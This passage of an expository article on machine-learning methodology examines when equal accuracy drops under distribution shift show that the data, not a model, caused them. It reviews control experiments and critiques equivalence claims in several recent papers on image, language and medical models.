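An author who blames the data is claiming that the shifted test set is harder for any model. Two other explanations would produce the same scores, and different controls separate them:

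| Explanation for the equal drops | Control |
|---|---|
| The shifted test set is harder for any model | Train each method on data from the new source and test it there, or have people judge the items |
| Both methods share a part, such as a pretrained network or the training data | Replace that part in both methods and measure the drops again |
| The methods have different faults that cost the same | Compare the errors item by item, or split each drop into parts |

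Hard questions alone can make models' errors overlap, so the controls interact. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, studied 72 language models on 14,042 questions. Once they accounted for some questions being harder for every model, most of the agreement beyond chance disappeared, and some pairs went from strongly positive agreement to slightly negative.

But they had to estimate the difficulty of each item from the models' own mistakes. In another experiment, they used 40 models of one type, random forests, to predict people's incomes. They rated the items that the forests got wrong together as hard, so the forests looked independent of one another. The forests' agreement reappeared only when the researchers added other types of model. A team with just a new method and a baseline therefore cannot distinguish hard items from shared faults without a varied panel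 of other models.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, show one way to use such a panel. For each pair among 38 language models, they set the chance level of agreement from how often the other 36 gave the same wrong answer to a question. If a new method and a baseline agree more often than this, they probably have something in common besides facing a hard test.

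Human performance gives a measure of difficulty that does not depend on any model. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) rates mathematics exam questions by how many examinees in a national cohort got them wrong. It argues that defining difficulty by the models' own behaviour would make it impossible to ask whether models and people fail on the same questions. For eye photographs, a team could have several doctors grade both test sets without knowing which is which.

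### When the test set really is harder

The best-known shared drop in image recognition came mostly from the test images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reported that every model lost accuracy on a new test set built like ImageNet's own, but the models ranked in almost the same order. The researchers attributed the drops to slightly harder images. They had tried to prevent a difference in difficulty by matching the two sets on selection frequency, the share of annotators who judge that an image fits its label.

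Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching had failed because a handful of annotators gives only a noisy measurement of selection frequency. They compare it to matching fair coins with rigged coins that always land heads. If you flip each fair coin ten times and keep those with ten heads, their records match those of the rigged coins, but they are still fair. When the researchers showed each image to 40 new annotators, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 of the original 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained.

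So the data can cause a shared drop, as step 5 says. But the evidence for this came from measuring the images again. Testing more models would have shown more drops without making their cause any clearer.

### Source drop and target drop

Another way to measure difficulty is to train the same method on the new data. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, did this for 21 language models on seven tasks, covering more than 14,000 shifts between domains such as book reviews and airline reviews. They define two drops:

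*source drop = score on the original domain − score on the new domain*

*target drop = score on the new domain after training there − score on the new domain after training on the original one*

The drop used so far is the source drop, which is a model's score on its own domain minus its score on the new one. The target drop instead subtracts the model's score on the new domain from the score it would get there if it had been trained on that domain. In their example, a model scores 90 on its own domain and 75 on two others, so the source drop is 15 points on both. If trained on the first of these domains, the model would score 80 there, and if trained on the second, it would score 70 there. The target drops are therefore 5 and −5. On the second domain, the whole loss comes from harder data.

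Two methods with equal source drops can therefore have very different target drops. With invented scores:

| | Original domain | New domain | New domain, after training there | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 92 | 80 | 90 | 12 | 10 |
| Baseline | 90 | 78 | 79 | 12 | 1 |

The baseline does about as well on the new data as it could, while the new method could do much better but fails to carry over what it learned.

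In the study, for models fine-tuned on each domain, differences in difficulty between domains explained at least 75% of the variation in source drops on five of the seven tasks. This supports authors who attribute drops to the data. But on most tasks, more than half of the shifts caused both a source drop and a target drop for these models, so difficulty was rarely the whole explanation.

The control is hard to run because it requires enough labelled data from the new domain to train a model. With too little data, that model will score too low, and the target drop will look smaller than it is.

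### Parts that both methods share

A new method and its baseline often start from the same pretrained network, which may have a weakness that both inherit. Choosing a baseline with a different design does not solve this if it learned from the same data. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks all trained on ImageNet, and the highest κ, 0.79, was between two from different families, one with 18 layers and the other with 121.

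Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% for random guessing. It was 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture and 6.6 points higher for models from the same company. Shared parts can be hard to spot. On another leaderboard, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong.

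Shared parts do not explain all of this overlap. More accurate models agreed more even when they had different makers and architectures. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports strongly correlated errors across 105 pairs of models that estimated quantities, but no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs. Similar training text, the questions or mistakes in the answer key could have caused the correlation. The researchers flagged 5.5% of the key's answers as possibly wrong, and removing those questions changed the errors little, which leaves the first two explanations.

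A team can test a shared part it suspects of causing the drops by replacing it in both methods, for instance with a network pretrained on different data. If both drops shrink, the original network contributed to them. The team could then say that the loss is not specific to its method, but it would be wrong to say that its method does not cause the loss, because the team chose that network and can choose another.

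### Splitting a drop into parts

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide one model's drop according to what changed in the data:

1. Train a separate classifier to tell original inputs from shifted ones.
2. Give more weight to the inputs that this classifier finds hard to place. These are the kinds of input common to both sources.
3. Compute the model's average error on all original data, on the common inputs with original outcomes, on the common inputs with shifted outcomes, and on all shifted data.

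The difference between each average and the next is one part of the drop. The first part comes from harder examples of a familiar kind, the second from a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, and the last from examples that were rare or absent in training.

They checked the method on cases where they knew the answer. In one, they left education out of a model that predicted employment, and its accuracy fell from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland. The method assigned 6.3 of the 8.4 lost points to a changed relation between the inputs and employment, and adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on everyone. The method assigned nearly all of the 17.4 lost points to unfamiliar examples.

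Their satellite images provide a real case of nearly equal drops with different causes. They compared standard training with DANN, a method that uses unlabelled images from the new period to make a network's internal features look alike before and after the shift:

| Part of the drop, in points | Standard training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Harder but familiar examples | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| Changed relation between features and land use | −0.04 | 5.29 |
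| Rare or unseen examples | 4.62 | 1.49 |
| Total | 7.40 | 7.03 |

The totals differ by less than half a point, but three quarters of DANN's drop came from a part that was practically zero under standard training. DANN did make the features look alike across the two periods, but the same features then stood for different land uses in each. An author who compared only the totals could have concluded that DANN's drop was not specific to DANN.

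The split requires some inputs common to both sources, and it works for scores that average over items, such as accuracy, but not for the AUC. It shows only which kind of change hurt the model, so in the employment example someone still had to guess that education was the missing variable.

### Worse models or less informative data

Researchers who study a model's internal activity face the same ambiguity. A probe is a simple predictor that estimates a quantity from that activity, and a high score suggests that the model represents the quantity. If the score falls under shift, the representation may have become worse, or the new data may contain less information for any model to represent.

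Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, a paper from October, separates the two by placing each score between a floor and a ceiling. The networks in the main experiment combine the results of several scientific studies into one estimate. To weight the studies correctly, a network must infer how much their true effects differ, which the input does not state. After the shift, each study's own measurement noise dominates and hides these differences. The probe predicts the studies' total weight:

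| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Floor: best prediction from the stated noise levels alone | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Probe score | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling: best prediction from the whole input | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of the range between floor and ceiling | 78% | 82% |

The last row is (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor). The score fell by more than a third, but the network still achieved about four fifths of the improvement over the floor that the data allowed. Garg concludes that the information was lost from the data, not from the representation.

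This does not rule out a fault in some part of the network. Before the shift, its final estimates had almost the same error as those of an ideal estimator that knew the hidden differences. After the shift, their error was more than twice the ideal estimator's. Part of that gap may reflect the ideal estimator's extra knowledge, but the network may also have made poorer use of information it still represented.

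Garg could compute the ceiling exactly because the experiment used artificial data. For photographs, a team would have to estimate it, perhaps from a model trained at the new hospital. If the estimate is too low, the model under test looks better than it is.

### What the argument gets right

An equal drop in the baseline is still evidence of a common cause. It shows that the shift also harms an ordinary model, and a fault unique to the new method would normally make that method's drop larger than the baseline's.

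The strength of this evidence depends on how easily a match could arise by coincidence. Suppose two unrelated faults could each cause a drop of 0 to 20 points, with every value equally likely. The two drops would be within 2 points of each other 19% of the time. If a common cause always produced such a match, a match would be about five times as likely under a common cause as under unrelated faults. With three baselines, each with its own unrelated fault, all three would match the new method less than 1% of the time. Matching several different baselines is therefore much stronger evidence than matching one, though three baselines built on the same pretrained network add little to the evidence from one.

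Equal drops also don't rule out a large fault in just one model, because a benefit unique to that model can offset it. If a new method's design reduces its drop under shift by 6 points and a bug in its image processing increases it by 6, its drop will equal the baseline's. Authors who expected their method to be more robust than the baseline should treat an equal drop as a reason to look for such a bug.

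## How machine-learning papers argue that a drop is shared

In several recent papers, researchers measure how much each model's performance drops, see that the drops are similar, and conclude that the data caused both. They skip step 3 of the five-step argument, the test of the difference in drops.

A reader can often estimate from the published numbers how far apart the true drops could be. The intervals recomputed below are unpaired, so paired ones would usually be narrower.

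### "Equivalent collapse" on rice leaves

*Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (Paul, 2026) uses three collections of rice leaf photographs, totaling 5,419 images. Paul trained three convolutional networks, a standard type of image model, on one collection and tested them on another, covering all six directions of transfer with three random seeds each. As a control, Paul fitted a simple classifier to the output of DINOv2, a pretrained network with a different design. The score is macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each disease and averages over the diseases.

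| | Same collection | Other collections | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.721 | 0.451 | 0.270 |
| Convolutional networks | 0.719 | 0.436 | 0.283 |

Paul called this "equivalent cross-dataset collapse" and took it as "ruling out architecture inductive bias as the primary driver" (inductive bias means the assumptions built into a network's design). He gave no test of the difference and no equivalence margin.

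The drops differ by 0.013, but the scores on other collections have standard deviations of 0.198 and 0.169 over 18 results each. If the results were independent, the 95% interval for the difference in drops would run from about −0.14 to +0.11, and including the uncertainty in the scores on the same collection would widen it. DINOv2 could lose anywhere from half as much as the other networks to 40% more. The 18 results come from only six directions of transfer, which would also widen the interval, but both kinds of model were tested on the same six, which would narrow it. These last two effects would roughly cancel if the two kinds of model had scores with a correlation of 0.8 across the six directions.

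Equal drops would not have ruled out the architecture as a cause either. DINOv2 differs from the other networks in its design and earlier training, and it stayed frozen while the others adapted to the leaf images, so a weakness from one difference could offset a strength from another. Paul also found that stronger augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, raised the convolutional networks' scores on other collections by 0.070 on average (p < 0.001). This gain was a quarter of their drop, so part of the drop depended on how he trained the models.

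He was more careful with his other null results. When removing the background from the photographs raised scores by 0.066 with p = 0.062, he reported a possible benefit that did not reach significance. When heat maps of 12 predictions showed no significant difference between right and wrong answers, he warned that the sample might be too small. The sample in the comparison with DINOv2 might also be too small.

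### Within one standard deviation

In *Fusing conveyor-belt images with existing in-line weight records*, the researchers trained models to sort tobacco leaves into nine grades, using 24,272 leaves photographed on 34 days. When they split the photographs at random, leaves from the same day appeared in both the training and test data. When they tested only on days missing from the training data, accuracy dropped by more than half. They repeated the experiment with a second network to see whether the drop was specific to the first network.

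| | Random split | Unseen days | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 34.6% | 41.5 points |
| DenseNet-121 | 71.5% | 33.8% | 37.6 points |

They called the collapse "architecture-independent", partly because each version of DenseNet-121 scored within one standard deviation of its ResNet-50 counterpart on unseen days. But this compares the networks only after the shift. ResNet-50 had led by 4.6 points on the random split, so nearly equal scores on unseen days mean its score dropped more. The drops differ by 3.9 points, with a 95% interval from about −5 to +13 points, based on three folds of days and three random splits.

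One standard deviation is also a poor threshold for comparing averages, because it does not shrink as runs are added. With 25 independent runs per method, two averages one standard deviation apart would differ by 3.5 standard errors, which is highly significant.

Both networks lost more than 37 points, so the experiment shows that the collapse is not specific to ResNet-50. That was the researchers' main concern, and it undermines earlier reports of 80–99% accuracy if those studies mixed days in the same way. The experiment does not show that the two networks lose the same amount.

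The researchers also treated two other non-significant results as evidence of equality. A model trained on a random split scored 37.9% on a further set of unseen days, and one trained with whole days held out scored 31.4%. They called these scores "statistically comparable", but with three repetitions each, the interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +20 points. They also found that two more elaborate ways of combining photographs with leaf weights were not significantly better than simple averaging (p = 0.23 and 0.25), and took this as "confirming that the fusion-strategy space is saturated".

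They handled their main comparisons much better. They resampled whole days, because leaves from one day resemble each other, and reported a paired interval for each difference between models. Doing the same for the two networks would have shown how large a gap on unseen days is consistent with the data.

### A "model-independent" drop in breast imaging

Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, come closest to the five-step argument, because they were testing a model that some of them had developed. The model, IAIA-BL, classifies the edge of a breast mass by comparing it with example masses, then uses the result to predict whether the mass is malignant. The researchers compared it with two baselines, ProtoPNet and VGG16. All three had learned from images taken at Duke University, and the researchers tested them on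 78 images from there and 103 from 58 patients at Emory University. The AUCs for classifying edges were:

| | Duke | Emory | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| VGG16 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The researchers described the drops on this task as similar. For malignancy, the models lost 0.12 on average, and the researchers attributed this "model-independent drop in performance" to shifts in the data and to the small datasets available.

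IAIA-BL lost 0.05 more than VGG16 at Emory. The published intervals for the four scores give a 95% interval of about −0.12 to +0.22 for that difference. At the upper end, IAIA-BL would lose nearly twice as much as VGG16. Pairing might narrow the interval by a third, but the interval would still include a substantial disadvantage for IAIA-BL.

All three models also start from the same pretrained VGG-16 network and were trained on the same Duke images. The researchers chose this so that differences in the underlying network would not obscure the effect of IAIA-BL's way of reasoning. The choice suits that purpose, but it makes the baselines weak evidence that the drop is independent of the model, since all three could have inherited the same weakness.

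### "Parity", "consistent" and "regardless of model"

Other papers use wording that could mean either that all the models get worse or that they get worse by the same amount.

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) reports that degradation is consistent "regardless of model size or family". The researchers trained three language models on one kind of user request and tested them on another. They compared each model's answers with those of a counterpart trained on the kind of request used in the test. When the training and test requests came from different user groups, the counterpart won 88% of comparisons on average and lost 2%. When they came from different time periods, it won 44% and lost 37%. These averages support the claim that such models get worse, at least across user groups, but they cannot show whether the three models get worse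 equally.

*Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the one of its two methods that needs less computation maintains "strict parity" under shift. Both methods estimate how confident an object detector should be by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off. On pictures of tattoos, one of the hardest shifts, one detector lost about 69% of its usual score, and the two methods' scores differed by less than 0.5%. The researchers based their conclusion on this small gap, which cannot support a claim of non-inferiority without a margin and an interval.

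A significant result can also be mistaken for evidence that models degrade equally. *OODBench* (2026) measures how much performance nine models that process images and text lose on hard but ordinary examples and on examples unlike the training data. The losses varied less between models on the unfamiliar examples (p = 0.02), which the paper describes as a "more consistent (model-independent) performance degradation". But the test compares two variances and does not show that either is close to zero. The variance on hard examples was 4.6 times as large, so if the losses there had a standard deviation of 10 points, the losses on unfamiliar examples would still have one of almost 5. With nine models, the 95% interval for the ratio of the variances runs from just above 1 to about 20, so the two variances could also be nearly equal.

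Researchers can establish steps 1 and 2 carefully and leave readers to infer the rest. *ECG foundation models for cardiovascular screening* reports that three models that read heart recordings lost accuracy on young competitive athletes. Their AUCs fell by 0.169, 0.214 and 0.129, and each drop was significant on its own. The largest drop is two thirds larger than the smallest, though a reader might still conclude from the three significant results that the models share a weakness. A rough interval for the difference between the largest and smallest drops, worked back from the p-values, runs from −0.12 to +0.29.

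*Early warning of postoperative recurrence in trigeminal neuralgia*, a review that pools results from other studies, makes the clearest use of a non-significant test. It covers models that predict whether a type of facial nerve pain will return after surgery. Their pooled AUC was 0.81 in internal tests and 0.83 in external ones, with p = 0.49 for the difference. The researchers wrote that "limited evidence suggests consistent performance" and warned that external tests were scarce. Their caution was justified, because the 95% interval for the drop runs from about −0.09 to +0.05. This case differs from the five-step argument because it involves a single drop, and different models contributed to the two averages.

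### Shared ranks in CNS-Bench

A ranking can suggest that two models are equal even if the text never claims it. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 image classifiers on computer-generated pictures with 14 kinds of change, such as snow or a painting style, at increasing strengths. In one figure, two models have the same rank if their one-sigma intervals (one standard error on each side of the score) overlap.

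If two scores are independent and equally precise, their one-sigma intervals stop overlapping when the gap between the scores reaches two standard errors of a single score, which is 1.41 standard errors of the difference (p = 0.16). With 95% intervals, the same rule would separate the models only at about p = 0.006. Two models whose difference has p = 0.01 would therefore get different ranks with one-sigma intervals but the same rank with 95% intervals.

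The benchmark has 32,028 images at each strength, or about 2,300 for each kind of change. At 70% accuracy on one kind of change, the standard error is about 1 point, so models up to 1.9 points apart would share a rank. For a 1.9-point gap, the 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to +4.6 points. The ranking rule can also be inconsistent. A model at 71.5% would tie with models at 70% and 73%, but those two would not tie with each other.

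Dünkel and colleagues use the ranks to show that the order of models changes with the strength of the shift, and they do not claim that tied models are equally robust. On painting styles, a standard vision transformer did better than the other designs at mild strengths and worse at strong ones. Two models could therefore have equal average drops even though one is clearly better under mild shifts and the other under severe ones.

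### Papers that leave the question open

In the breast-tissue study described earlier, the two methods dropped by 0.107 and 0.080 AUC on 22 outside patients. The researchers did not claim that either method was more robust or that the two were equal. They also declined to take step 5. They said their design could not separate three possible causes of the drops: different scanners and stains, different labelling rules, and a small test set with a different balance of cases.

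Their published intervals for the four scores give an interval of about −0.13 to +0.18 for the difference in drops. Pairing might have told them much more. On the original test set, their paired interval for one method's lead over the other is less than a quarter as wide as an unpaired one. If pairing had worked as well on the 22 outside patients, the interval for the difference in drops would have been about −0.01 to +0.06. That would still include zero, but it would have ruled out most of the larger differences. (It would not cover variation between training runs. The researchers trained each model once, and retrained both without the outside institution's data before testing them there.)

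*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) reports overlapping intervals for two networks on a test set with only 20 cases of collapsed lung. The researchers wrote that the overlap limits their conclusions about that set, and they did not conclude that the networks perform equally well. With 20 positive cases, the 95% interval for an AUC of about 0.8 extends more than 0.1 to each side, no matter how many healthy patients the test set includes.

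*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compares two ways of training image models after matching them on original accuracy. At one level of accuracy, the average difference in robustness was −0.8 points, which the planned analysis labelled "a candidate null". Because the three training runs of one method spanned 4.3 points, the paper declines to summarise the comparison with that average. With that spread, the average of three runs is uncertain by more than 5 points in either direction.

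Treating a non-significant result as proof of no difference can discourage research that would find one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a set of tests for methods meant to help models cope with unfamiliar data. When the researchers tuned every method with equal care, none beat standard training by a significant margin, but they did not claim that no method could. A year later, Cha and colleagues reported that SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many training steps, raised accuracy on unfamiliar data by an average of 1.6 points across five benchmarks.

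### Why the argument persists

Repeating experiments takes expensive computing time. The breast-tissue researchers needed 110 to 185 hours on a high-end chip to run all their experiments with one random seed, so five seeds would take roughly 550 to 925 hours. Knopov and Shvai calculated that about 12 runs per method were needed, where the original study had two. Often the main obstacle is too little data. More runs would not have given the breast-tissue study more than 22 outside patients or the tobacco study more than 34 days, and collecting such data can be much slower than training.

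Null results also often suit the people who report them. A more efficient method is attractive if it performs as well as the alternatives, and a team can defend its own model by showing that the baselines drop too. The tobacco researchers, who reported about 35% accuracy, used the second network to support their claim that "This is not a failure of our models". Paul had no method of his own to defend, so self-interest is not the whole explanation. Ruling out a cause also makes a study's conclusion simpler.

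Papers give reviewers little information that would expose the gap. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing*, Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2018) found that about two thirds of the experimental papers at a leading language-processing conference in 2017 reported no significance test. Conferences have since asked for more. In its 2025 checklist, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asks authors whether they report error bars or other information about statistical significance. It also asks what kind of variation the error bars capture, and accepts one-sigma bars if authors label them.

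Those questions help readers judge a claim that one method is better, but they help less with a claim that two methods are the same, because the checklist does not ask what difference would be too small to matter. An author can report averages and standard deviations over three seeds, call the drops similar, and still answer every question about error bars truthfully.
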